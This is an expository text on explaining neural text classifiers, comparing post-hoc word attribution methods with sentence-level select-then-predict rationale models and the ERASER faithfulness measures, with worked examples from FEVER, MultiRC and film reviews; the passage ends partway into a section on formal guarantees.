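# Sentence-level rationales and post-hoc attribution as explanations of neural text models

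## Two ways to explain a text model's prediction

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which turn the words into lists of numbers and compute a label from them in millions of small steps that individually mean little to a person inspecting them. A doctor or judge who relies on the label may want to know which part of the text led to it, and researchers have developed two main ways to point to that part.

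Post-hoc attribution is applied to a trained model. The model predicts from the whole text, and a separate procedure then scores each word's contribution to the prediction. In a select-then-predict model, a selector first picks out part of the text, and a predictor then assigns the label from that part alone. The part of the text offered as the reason for a prediction is called a rationale, or a sentence-level rationale if it consists of whole sentences.

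*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) gives an example in which a model receives the claim "Joan Crawford has had four marriages" and an extract from an encyclopaedia article on the actress, and must answer SUPPORTS or REFUTES. Much of the extract covers other topics, such as her withdrawal from public life in the 1970s and her bad relations with two of her children. Two sentences bear on the claim, and a reader could reach the right answer, SUPPORTS, from either. One is "Crawford married four times." The other describes each marriage in turn, the first three ending in divorce and the last with her husband's death. An attribution method would shade individual words throughout the extract, perhaps "married" and "four" darkly and "divorce" more faintly. A sentence-level select-then-predict model would return the label and one of the two sentences.

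### How a transformer mixes words

Shading single words is less straightforward than it looks, because of the way current networks process text. Most of the models in this research are transformers, and the one that researchers have used most is BERT, a language model from Google that they adapt to the task at hand. BERT splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, twelve in the standard version. In each layer every token's vector yields a query, a key and a value, and the layer computes

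Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens and d is the length of a query. In words: the layer compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens, the softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's new vector is built from the weighted sum of the values. Several of these "heads" run side by side in each layer. At the top, a final step computes the label from the vector of a special marker at the start of the input.

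So the vector at the position of "four" already contains some information from "married" after one layer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much this mixing occurs. They passed 408 short texts through BERT and used each internal vector's sensitivity to each input token to estimate what share of the vector came from the token at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, a different token contributed most at 30% of positions. Even so, a linear transformation could recover the original token from 93% of the last-layer vectors.

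A score on an upper-layer vector may therefore reflect a word's neighbours as much as the word itself. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, consider it misleading to print such scores as a heatmap over the original words. This objection applies most strongly to attention weights. It applies less to methods that trace the output back to the input vectors, before the model mixes information between words, because those scores do belong to the word at that position. But even those scores depend on the surrounding words. For example, the output may respond strongly to "four" only because "married" is next to it.

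### Scoring words after the prediction

Let F(x) be the score or probability that a model gives to its label for an input x. Gradient saliency measures how strongly F responds to a tiny change in a word's vector. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) approximates the network near the given input by a linear function and takes the absolute value of the slope, |∂F/∂e|, for each number e in a word's vector. In "I hate the movie", "hate" had high saliency in all three networks tested. In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the saliency in one network fell on the second clause, but that network still labelled the sentence very negative, so the paper calls first derivatives a rough approximation.

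This procedure gives a score for each number in the vector, and a reader wants one for each word. A user can take the length of the gradient vector, ‖∂F/∂xᵢ‖, for word i. Another option, which *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) adopts, is to multiply each slope by the number it belongs to and add up the products. This is input times gradient:

scoreᵢ = Σₖ xᵢₖ · ∂F/∂xᵢₖ

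where k runs over the numbers in the vector of word i. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare this with the way analysts read a linear model, where a coefficient times the value of its feature gives the feature's contribution.

The trouble is that a network is not linear, and its slope at one point can be uninformative. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both methods give x no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. A classifier that is already almost certain of SUPPORTS can be in a similar position. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input:

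IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the other half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of ½ × 2 = 1. For text, the baseline can be a vector of zeros. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the whole change in the output, a property called completeness.

Completeness does not determine how credit is divided among the inputs. Suppose F returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input values are (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while the Shapley method gives each input half. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) describes the Shapley method as averaging each word's marginal contribution over possible combinations of words. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over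 the other is somewhat subjective. They had also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its class to meet certain requirements. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer four characterisations of the method.

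LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random sets of words from the text, record the model's output for each damaged copy, and fit a simple linear model g to the results. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) · (F(z) − g(z′))²

over the damaged copies z, where z′ records which words are still present and the weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. A cap on the number of words in g keeps the explanation short. The coefficient of "four" then estimates how much the presence of that word adds to the probability of SUPPORTS. If the model is far from linear even close to the original text, Ribeiro and colleagues concede, there may be no faithful explanation of this form.

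Word scores can reveal problems that accuracy alone does not. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" from the message headers. That word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

Attention weights, the softmax outputs described earlier, require no extra computation because the model produces them while making its prediction. Users often treat them as word scores, for instance by averaging the weights from the start-of-input marker to each word across all heads of a layer. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, see no compelling reason to do so. They argue that saliency methods are better suited to showing a developer which input words mattered, and that attention also supplies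 one weight per word only by coincidence.

### Predicting from an extract

In a select-then-predict model, the selector receives the Crawford extract and returns, say, "Crawford married four times." The predictor receives only the claim and this sentence, and outputs SUPPORTS. As Jain and colleagues point out, no other words in the extract can have contributed to the predictor's answer, however complicated the predictor is. The claim itself can still contribute, and the labels of some claims can be predicted without any document.

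The assurance covers only which sentence the prediction was based on. Glockner and colleagues describe their model as faithful by design, but add that it does not show whether all the information in the chosen sentence mattered. The extract also does not show why the selector preferred it to the other sentence about the marriages. Some selectors learn to choose from examples of good evidence, while others learn without them.

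### Faithful and plausible explanations

Both kinds of explanation can be convincing but wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. The paper's example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

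An explanation can also be faithful to the model without matching an expert's judgement of the evidence. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, consider the one-line review "A horror movie that lacks cohesion". A model may have learned that horror films tend to get poor ratings and so treat the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review. An explanation that highlights "horror" is then faithful, although no expert would mark that word as evidence for the verdict.

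Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they knew how the model worked they would not need an explanation. Nor is an explanation shown to be faithful when it helps users perform better. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that highlighted content words, accept more of the right answers and do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresented the model.

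Jacovi and Goldberg are equally suspicious of models built to be interpretable. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same tests as post-hoc methods. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) take the opposite view of models that select text first, regarding them as inherently faithful if the selector and the predictor are independent. Both positions have some merit. The design of these models guarantees which text reached the predictor, a certainty that word scores can't offer. But it doesn't show how the predictor used that text, so it is fair to ask for tests of this.

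Jacovi and Goldberg also ask researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Because an explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, it loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input where the two don't match. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input.

### The ERASER benchmark

DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER to put numbers on such questions. It is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, with common measures for comparing models. Some of these measures score the overlap between a model's rationale and the human marks, which bears on plausibility. Two others aim at faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted label on the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

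comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing a rationale the model relied on should make it less confident. Sufficiency should be low, because the rationale alone should be enough to support the prediction. Suppose a model gives SUPPORTS a probability of 0.90 on the full Crawford extract, 0.35 without the rationale sentence, and 0.85 with only that sentence and the claim. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, both good results. Either value can be negative if the model becomes more confident on the shortened text.

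To apply the formulas to word scores, DeYoung and colleagues keep the highest-scoring words, up to the average number that people marked in that dataset. They also test a variant that averages the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They do not report the two measures for models that select text first, because they consider those models' explanations faithful by construction.

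The measures test faithfulness less directly than they seem to. The Crawford extract contains a second sentence that supports the claim, and a model may use it once the first is removed. The probability might then drop only to 0.88, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.02 even if the model had originally relied entirely on the first sentence. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues concentrate on sufficiency. Removing text may also produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data, which may account for part of a drop in probability. DeYoung and colleagues themselves say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

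In three of the seven datasets, the documents have many sentences but are short enough for Glockner and colleagues to have used them with BERT.

| Dataset | What the reader must do | Training cases | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Decide whether a document supports or refutes a claim | 97,957 | 327 |
| MultiRC | Decide whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 24,029 | 303 |
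| Movies | Decide whether a film review is positive or negative | 1,600 | 774 |

The Crawford example comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), for which annotators turned Wikipedia sentences into short claims and altered many of them, for instance by negation or by swapping one name for another. Annotators then judged each claim and recorded the sentences that settled it. Under their strict instructions, a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, since a person can hold two citizenships. ERASER leaves out the original data's third label, which marks claims that Wikipedia cannot settle. In the ERASER version, a single sentence is enough to settle 96,702 of the training claims, or 98.7%.

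Human annotators in FEVER marked evidence accurately but incompletely. Compared with experts who had no suggested time limit, they had a precision of 95.42% and found 72.36% of the evidence. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 sentences, most of them entries from lists of his films. A sentence that a selector picks may therefore be good evidence even if the annotators did not mark it.

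MultiRC requires the reader to combine sentences. One question asks what we see when we see lightning, and the proposed answer is a discharge of electrons. The passage says that the electrons are eventually discharged, and the next sentence adds that this is what we see as lightning. The reader needs both sentences to judge the answer. Every rationale in the dataset has at least two sentences, and 72% have exactly two.

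Each example in Movies consists of a review and an overall verdict, with no claim or question. Reviewers praise and complain in the same piece, so the reader has to weigh evidence for both labels. Annotators marked an average of 8.7 phrases and passages per review, which Glockner and colleagues had to convert to sentences.

### Why whole sentences

Glockner and colleagues describe the sentence as a compromise, since it is long enough to carry meaning but short enough to limit how much information each candidate holds. A sentence usually makes a statement that a person can check. A reader can tell whether "Crawford married four times" supports the claim, whereas "four" and "married" on their own could come from many different assertions. FEVER's annotators worked to the same standard, under a guideline to consider what they would have reason to believe "given only the selected sentences".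 A user can judge the output of a select-then-predict model in the same way without knowing anything about neural networks.

Selecting whole sentences also makes it harder for a selector to signal the label with meaningless tokens. Pruthi and colleagues note that, under one training method, a selector that can choose single tokens could extract a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The predictor would learn to classify reviews by these marks, and the rationale would be useless to the reader.

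A sentence can't always be understood on its own, though. Readers need to know whose article "Her first three marriages ended in divorce" comes from to recognize it as evidence about Crawford, and the FEVER annotators could use the page title to resolve such references. A selected sentence also doesn't show which of its words mattered. If a selector returns "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", the reader knows that the prediction came from that sentence, but not whether "horror" or "lacks cohesion" determined it.

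## How models that predict from selected sentences are built and trained

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A number called the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The training program computes how a tiny change in each of the network's parameters would affect the loss, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. This works only if tiny changes in the parameters lead to tiny changes in the loss.

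Choosing a sentence breaks that condition. Suppose a selector gives "Crawford married four times" a score of 0.60 and the sentence about her divorces 0.55, and passes the higher-scoring sentence to the predictor. If a training step raises the lower score to 0.56, the predictor still receives the same sentence and the loss doesn't change. If the score rises past 0.60, the predictor receives the other sentence and the loss jumps. The slope of the loss is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust the selector.

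Researchers have found several ways round this. They can have the model try random selections and learn from how well each one worked, or they can train the selector separately from the predictor. They can also give sentences fractional weights during training instead of keeping or dropping each one, or have the model answer from each sentence separately and compare the answers.

### Learning from sampled selections

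Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector and a predictor together, using only the labels as supervision. Their main data were beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. For a five-star appearance rating, a good rationale would be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The model selects words, not sentences, but several later designs tried to address its weaknesses.

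The selector is a recurrent network, an older type of network that processes text word by word. It runs over the review in both directions and gives each word a probability of being kept. The program then draws a random 1 or 0 for each word according to that probability to form a mask z. A second recurrent network receives only the words marked 1 and predicts the rating ŷ. In a variant, each word's probability also depends on the draws for earlier words, which helps the selector pick out phrases.

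With y as the true rating, the cost of a mask is

cost(z) = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The squared error is small if the selected words are enough to predict the rating. The λ₁ term increases with every word kept, and the λ₂ term increases with every switch between keeping and dropping. The penalty is therefore lower for one short phrase than for the same number of scattered words. In a ten-word text, the penalty for keeping words 3, 4 and 5 is 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, while the penalty for keeping words 2, 5 and 9 is 3λ₁ + 6λ₂.

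Ideally, training would minimise the average cost over all possible masks, weighted by their probabilities. But the average review has about 145 words, which allows some 4 × 10⁴³ masks. Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the slope from a few samples. If θ stands for the selector's parameters, the average cost is Σ p(z|x) · cost(z), and only p(z|x) depends on θ. The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so they can rewrite the slope of the average as

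∂/∂θ E[cost(z)] = E[cost(z) · ∂ log p(z|x)/∂θ]

The right-hand side is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so the program can estimate it by drawing a mask and multiplying its loss by the gradient of the mask's log-probability. This avoids differentiating through the selection itself. The method is called REINFORCE and comes from reinforcement learning.

The gradient estimate is right on average but noisy. In a one-word text, for example, the selector might keep the word with probability p = 0.5, and the loss might be 0.2 with the word and 0.8 without it. The average loss is 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p), which has a slope of −0.6, so training should raise p. A sample that keeps the word gives an estimate of 0.2 × 1/p = 0.4, and a sample that drops it gives 0.8 × (−1/(1 − p)) = −1.6. These average out to −0.6, but an update based on 0.4 alone would lower p instead of raising it.

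This noise becomes a practical problem when documents have hundreds of words. Jain and colleagues rebuilt the model with BERT-type networks and trained it on abstracts of clinical trials, using the same settings with five random starting points. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) ranged from 0.38 to 0.53. They also ran 20 searches for good values of λ₁ and λ₂, and many ended with a selector that kept the whole document or nothing. Researchers have still continued to work on selectors and predictors of this kind, for example in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023).

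### Training the selector on marked evidence

A selector can learn from human examples of what to select instead of by trial and error. Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019) hired doctors to create such examples for *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*. Each case pairs an article of about 4,200 words with a prompt that names a treatment, a comparator (such as a placebo) and an outcome. The model must decide whether the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. The doctors answered 10,137 prompts about 2,419 articles and marked a passage in support of each answer.

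Lehman and colleagues used these marks to label each sentence 1 if it contains a marked word and 0 otherwise, then trained a classifier to predict the labels. A separate predictor received every sentence the classifier tagged as evidence and no others. Because the classifier learns from the marks and the predictor from the answers, no gradient has to pass through the selection step. In the simplest version, both parts are logistic regressions that use only which words occur. The neural version first turns each sentence into a vector with a recurrent network.

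The prompt determines which sentences count as evidence. In one trial, patients on infliximab did not differ significantly from patients on placebo in period pain, but they took significantly more painkillers. A selector that receives only the article has no basis for choosing between these results. In the dataset, 67% of articles have prompts with different labels. Lehman and colleagues therefore tested a variant that also gives the sentence classifier the prompt, but this raised F1 only from 0.402 to 0.417.

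Lehman and colleagues also used the marked passages to pretrain the attention weights of a model that processes the whole article. During pretraining, the weights became good at separating evidence from other text, but this ability declined sharply once the model was trained on the answers. The researchers compare this decline to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. The pipeline avoids this problem because the selector is fully trained before the predictor uses its output.

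The pipeline's predictor can't recover a sentence that the selector missed. In Lehman and colleagues' experiments, finding the evidence was evidently much harder than interpreting it. When they skipped the selector and gave a predictor the doctors' own passages, its F1 was more than 20 points higher (on a scale of 0 to 100) than their best full-article model's.

Marking evidence is also expensive. Each prompt cost an average of $1.84: 99 cents for a doctor to write it with its answer and evidence, 58 cents for another doctor to answer it independently, and 27 cents to have the result checked. *Evidence Inference 2.0* (DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) later enlarged the dataset by 25%. For the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline with BERT as both the sentence selector and the predictor. Glockner and colleagues note that this version predicts from the single best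 sentence.

### Cutting the text with attribution scores

Jain and colleagues keep the separate training of the pipeline but replace the human marks with post-hoc attribution. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on whole texts and their labels.
2. Use this classifier to give every word an attribution score.
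3. Keep the k words with the highest scores, or the span of k words with the highest total, and discard the rest.
4. Train a new predictor on the remaining snippets, with the original labels.

For the scores, they tried gradients and the second-to-last layer's attention weights. They set k to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, rounded to the nearest ten percent of the document, which gave 20% for MultiRC and 30% for Movies. For datasets without human rationales, they used 20%.

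The rule for choosing words from their scores affects which words the reader sees. Suppose the words of "Crawford married four times" have scores of 0.10, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15, and "marriages" in the next sentence has 0.30. With k = 3, the highest-scoring words are "married", "four" and "marriages", while the highest-scoring span of three consecutive words is "married four times", with a total of 0.90. The span is easier to read, but it leaves out "marriages", which scores higher than "times".

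Neither rule follows sentence boundaries, so FRESH as tested is not a sentence-level method. It would be easy to adapt, because Jain and colleagues allow any rule that converts scores into snippets. The rule could keep the sentence with the highest average score per word, since a total would favour long sentences.

The attribution scores don't need to be faithful for FRESH to work. If attention weights are a poor guide to what the first classifier relied on, FRESH may cut out useful text and make the new predictor less accurate, but the snippet is still the only document text the new predictor receives. The snippet explains the new predictor's answer, not the first classifier's, so FRESH doesn't help someone understand a model already in use.

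Jain and colleagues' method can also include a separate extractor, a network trained to reproduce the selections. This alone did not improve results, but it allows the extractor to learn from text that people have marked.

### Softening the choice during training

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, return to joint training, but their model selects whole sentences and doesn't use REINFORCE, which they found unstable. They call the method Sparse IB, after the information bottleneck, the idea of compressing an input X into a representation Z that retains little information about X but as much as possible about the label Y. Here, Z is the set of selected sentences.

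The amounts of information involved are too hard to compute directly, so Paranjape and colleagues derive a loss that can stand in for them:

L = E[−log q(y | m ⊙ x)] + β Σⱼ KL(θⱼ ‖ π)

The selector gives sentence j a probability θⱼ of being kept, and m is a mask drawn from these probabilities. The expression m ⊙ x stands for the text that survives the mask, and q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label y on the basis of that text. The number π is a prior, set in advance, for the share of sentences to keep. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far θⱼ is from π:

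KL(θ ‖ π) = θ log(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

With π = 0.2 and β = 1 (the β used in the experiments), a sentence with a selection probability of 0.2 adds nothing to the loss, one with a probability of 0.9 adds 1.15, and one with a probability of 0.02 adds 0.15. A confident choice therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than the amount it adds.

A penalty for each selected sentence, like Lei and colleagues' penalty for each word, has no target and keeps favouring shorter selections. Even when the penalty applies only to sentences beyond a target, models tend to select fewer than the target. On MultiRC, with a target of 25%, a model trained this way kept an average of 11% of the sentences, while Sparse IB kept 26%. On FEVER, with a target of 20%, they kept 17% and 21% respectively.

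Paranjape and colleagues describe this version of Sparse IB as unsupervised, but they tuned their models for the best overlap with human rationales on held-out development data. They tried values of π from 0.05 to 0.50 and chose 0.20 for FEVER, 0.25 for MultiRC and 0.40 for Movies. Someone with a new dataset and no human rationales would have to choose π another way, for instance by weighing accuracy against rationale length.

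The remaining problem is that a randomly drawn mask of ones and zeros blocks the gradient. Sparse IB gets round this with the Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth imitation of the random draw. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) had already used the same trick in a version of Lei and colleagues' model, to make training faster and more stable. For a choice between keeping and dropping a sentence, the standard formula is

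m* = σ((log θ − log(1 − θ) + g₁ − g₀) / τ)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and g₁ and g₀ are random numbers from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution. Paranjape and colleagues print a shorter version with one noise term. The temperature τ, which they set to 0.7, controls how close the results come to 0 or 1.

Suppose the selector keeps a sentence with probability 0.8, so that log θ − log(1 − θ) = 1.39. If g₁ − g₀ is −0.5, m* is σ(0.89/0.7) = 0.78, and the sentence is mostly kept. If g₁ − g₀ is −2, m* is 0.29. All the randomness comes from g₁ and g₀, which don't depend on the selector, so for any given draw a tiny change in θ produces a tiny change in m*, and the gradient can pass through.

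At test time, the model chooses sentences without randomness. It ranks them by θ and keeps the top share π, so it keeps two sentences from a ten-sentence FEVER document, even though one is enough for almost all FEVER claims.

### Why the text must be cut before the predictor encodes it

With a value such as 0.29, it is unclear what the predictor receives, which matters because BERT mixes information between words in every layer. Suppose a model encodes the whole Crawford extract and then keeps only the vectors for "Her first three marriages ended in divorce". These vectors already contain information from "Crawford married four times". The predictor could therefore answer from a sentence that the reader never sees, and the displayed rationale would falsely reassure the reader.

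To prevent this, the model must remove the unselected text before the predictor starts encoding. This happens automatically in the designs of Lei et al., Lehman et al. and Jain et al., because the predictor is a separate network that starts from the selected words.

Sparse IB masks dropped sentences inside the predictor, in every layer and attention head, rather than deleting them from the input. Each word in a dropped sentence gets an attention weight of zero, so it can't affect any other word's vector. This effectively deletes the sentence. Masking only the last layer would not, because earlier layers would already have mixed information from the dropped sentence into other words' vectors. Sparse IB never masks the claim or question.

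The paper is ambiguous about whether the predictor receives information from dropped sentences. It defines the predictor's input as the mask multiplied by the sentence vectors, and the only sentence vectors it has described by then come from the selector, which has processed the whole document. If the predictor used those vectors, the ones for kept sentences would already contain information from dropped sentences. But the predictor more likely encodes the masked text itself, since it and the selector start from different pretrained transformers and the appendix gives the predictor's input as the question followed by the masked text. In that case, Sparse IB meets the requirement at test time.

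During training, the predictor isn't fully limited to the selected sentences, because a sentence with a mask value of 0.29 can still contribute a little. The guarantee still holds for later predictions, when sentences are either in or out, but the predictor learns from slightly different inputs than it will have to work with. Jain and colleagues raise a related concern that methods that soften the choice tend to set the vectors of dropped words to zero, which may disturb the training of transformers.

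### Answering from each sentence separately

During training, Glockner and colleagues' model predicts an answer from every sentence instead of choosing among them, and it learns which answers to be confident in.

A document with n sentences yields n + 1 candidates. Each of the first n pairs the claim or question with one sentence. The last, the query-only candidate, contains only the claim or question, because some claims can be judged from their wording alone. BERT encodes each candidate separately, so a candidate's encoding contains no information from the document's other sentences. A final layer then gives candidate i a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each label.

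The confidence of a candidate is its highest logit, whichever label that belongs to:

cᵢ = max(zᵢ)

A softmax turns the confidences into weights:

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

Each candidate also has its own loss lᵢ, the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct label. The loss for the whole document is the weighted sum

L = Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ

Take a claim with the correct label SUPPORTS, a document of two sentences, and τ = 1:

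| Candidate | Logit for SUPPORTS | Logit for REFUTES | Confidence c | Weight w | Loss l | w × l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.644 | 0.033 |
| Sentence 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.84 | 0.079 | 0.066 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 1.037 | 0.117 |

The exponentials of the confidences are 1.22, 20.09 and 2.72, and their sum is 24.03, so sentence 1 gets a weight of 20.09/24.03 ≈ 0.84. Its loss is small because the prediction from it gives SUPPORTS a probability of 92%. The prediction from sentence 2 leans towards REFUTES and has a large loss, but its weight is low. The total loss is about 0.216.

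To make a prediction, the model picks the candidate with the highest weight and returns that candidate's highest-scoring label:

r̂ = argmaxᵢ wᵢ,  ŷ = argmax(z_r̂)

In the example, the model returns sentence 1 and SUPPORTS. It doesn't combine predictions from different sentences, so the label isn't affected by sentence 2, which leans towards REFUTES. If the query-only candidate is selected, the model returns no sentence, which tells the user that the wording of the claim was enough for the prediction.

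The softmax over the confidences is essential. If the model multiplied each loss by its raw confidence instead, it could push the total towards minus infinity by making all the confidences very negative, without learning anything about the labels. The softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so the model can lower the weight of one candidate only by raising the weight of others.

The total loss L is the weighted average of the candidates' losses. Its slope with respect to the confidence that sets candidate i's weight is wᵢ(lᵢ − L)/τ, where wᵢ is the candidate's weight, lᵢ is its loss and τ is the temperature. This part of the training therefore lowers confidence in candidates whose loss is above L and raises it in those whose loss is below. When L is 0.216, confidence falls for sentence 2, whose loss is 1.037, and rises for sentence 1, whose loss is 0.079. In this way the model learns to find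 evidence without evidence labels.

The confidence is a raw logit rather than a probability, which affects how candidates are weighted. Logits of (5, 4) and (−5, −6) both give the first label a probability of 73%, but a candidate with the first pair gets a far larger weight. The model can therefore favour a label for a sentence while giving that sentence little weight as evidence. It uses the same logits for selection and prediction, so it has a single network instead of a separate selector and predictor.

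A lower temperature makes the model concentrate its weight on the top-scoring sentence sooner. In the example, the weight of sentence 1 rises to 0.98 with τ = 0.5 and drops to 0.62 with τ = 2. Concentrating the weight early is risky if the sentences that score highest at first are poor choices. Glockner and colleagues suspect that this explains why their results on MultiRC depended so much on the random starting point. In one of three runs, the selected sentences never matched the human evidence.

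Another weakness is that the loss uses the document's label for every candidate sentence, even those that suggest the opposite label. When a negative film review praises the actors, training either teaches the model to treat praise as negative or makes it less confident about praise in general. This is less of a problem in FEVER and MultiRC, where a document usually contains evidence for or against a claim but not both.

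Separate encoding also requires all the candidates for a document to fit into memory together, and a 20-sentence document has 190 possible pairs of sentences. In a two-sentence variant, BERT therefore encodes each sentence once, and the model merges the vectors of a pair by taking the larger value at each position. BERT never processes the two sentences together, which may be why the variant rarely selected pairs. Except for a version trained with marked evidence on MultiRC, no model selected two sentences in more than 1.3% of cases.

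The model does not receive the neighbouring sentences, so it cannot use them to work out what a pronoun refers to. Glockner and colleagues recommend always showing users the selected sentence in its original context, partly because someone could deliberately exploit the model's lack of context.

### Adding marked evidence to the other designs

Lehman and colleagues' pipeline requires training on human-marked rationales, which is optional in the other designs. Jain and colleagues added this supervision to Lei and colleagues' model through a loss term that penalises the selector for disagreeing with the human marks. In FRESH, they trained the extractor on a mixture of human marks and selections based on attribution scores. The added supervision helped FRESH slightly and Lei and colleagues' model considerably on the clinical trials, but helped neither on MultiRC.

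Paranjape and colleagues replace the KL term with

γ Σⱼ −m̂ⱼ log θⱼ

where m̂ⱼ is 1 for a marked sentence and 0 for any other, and γ sets the strength of the signal. This raises the probability of marked sentences. As printed, it has no penalty for keeping unmarked ones, but the fixed share π still limits how many the model selects at test time. In their main experiment, only a quarter of the training examples had marks.

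Glockner and colleagues add a yes-or-no loss for each candidate sentence, which raises the confidence for marked sentences and lowers it for the rest. For a marked sentence, they use the logit of the correct label instead of the highest logit. If annotators had marked sentence 2 in the example above, the added loss would raise its SUPPORTS logit of 0.4. Using the highest logit would instead raise its REFUTES logit of 1.0, increasing the model's confidence in the wrong label.

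Such supervision stabilised training on MultiRC. But FEVER's annotators missed some of the evidence, so a loss that treats every unmarked sentence as irrelevant will sometimes penalise the model for selecting a relevant one.

Glockner and colleagues also consider rationales more trustworthy without supervision, because the model then selects a sentence only if it helps with the task. A supervised model may select a sentence because it resembles the ones people marked. This is a good reason to avoid supervision when the aim is to find out which shortcuts a dataset allows. The reason is weaker when the aim is to give users evidence they can check, since a sentence that helps the model through a shortcut is of little use to them.

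### How the designs differ

| Design | What the selector sees | How much it may pick | What supervision it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | The whole text | Any number of words, at a charge per word | Labels; marked evidence optional |
| Lehman and colleagues | Each sentence, with the prompt in one variant | Every sentence it tags as evidence | Labels and marked evidence |
| FRESH (Jain and colleagues) | The whole text and any question | A preset number of words, scattered or in one span | Labels; marked evidence optional |
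| Sparse IB (Paranjape and colleagues) | The whole text and any claim or question | A preset share π of the sentences | Labels, plus some marked evidence to tune π; more for training is optional |
| Glockner and colleagues | Each sentence separately, with any claim or question | One sentence or none; up to two in a variant | Labels; marked evidence optional |

A selector that processes the whole text can work out who "her" refers to and which of two similar sentences is more relevant. But it may also work out the label and encode it in its choice of text, as in Pruthi and colleagues' example of the full stops and commas. Selecting whole sentences makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Glockner and colleagues' model scores each sentence without access to the others, so it has less opportunity to do this, but it also loses the context.

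## What can be proved about each kind of explanation

A select-then-predict model computes its label in two steps, so its guarantee is easy to state. Let s(x) be the rationale that the selector takes from a document x, q the claim, and p the predictor. The label is then

ŷ = p(q, s(x))

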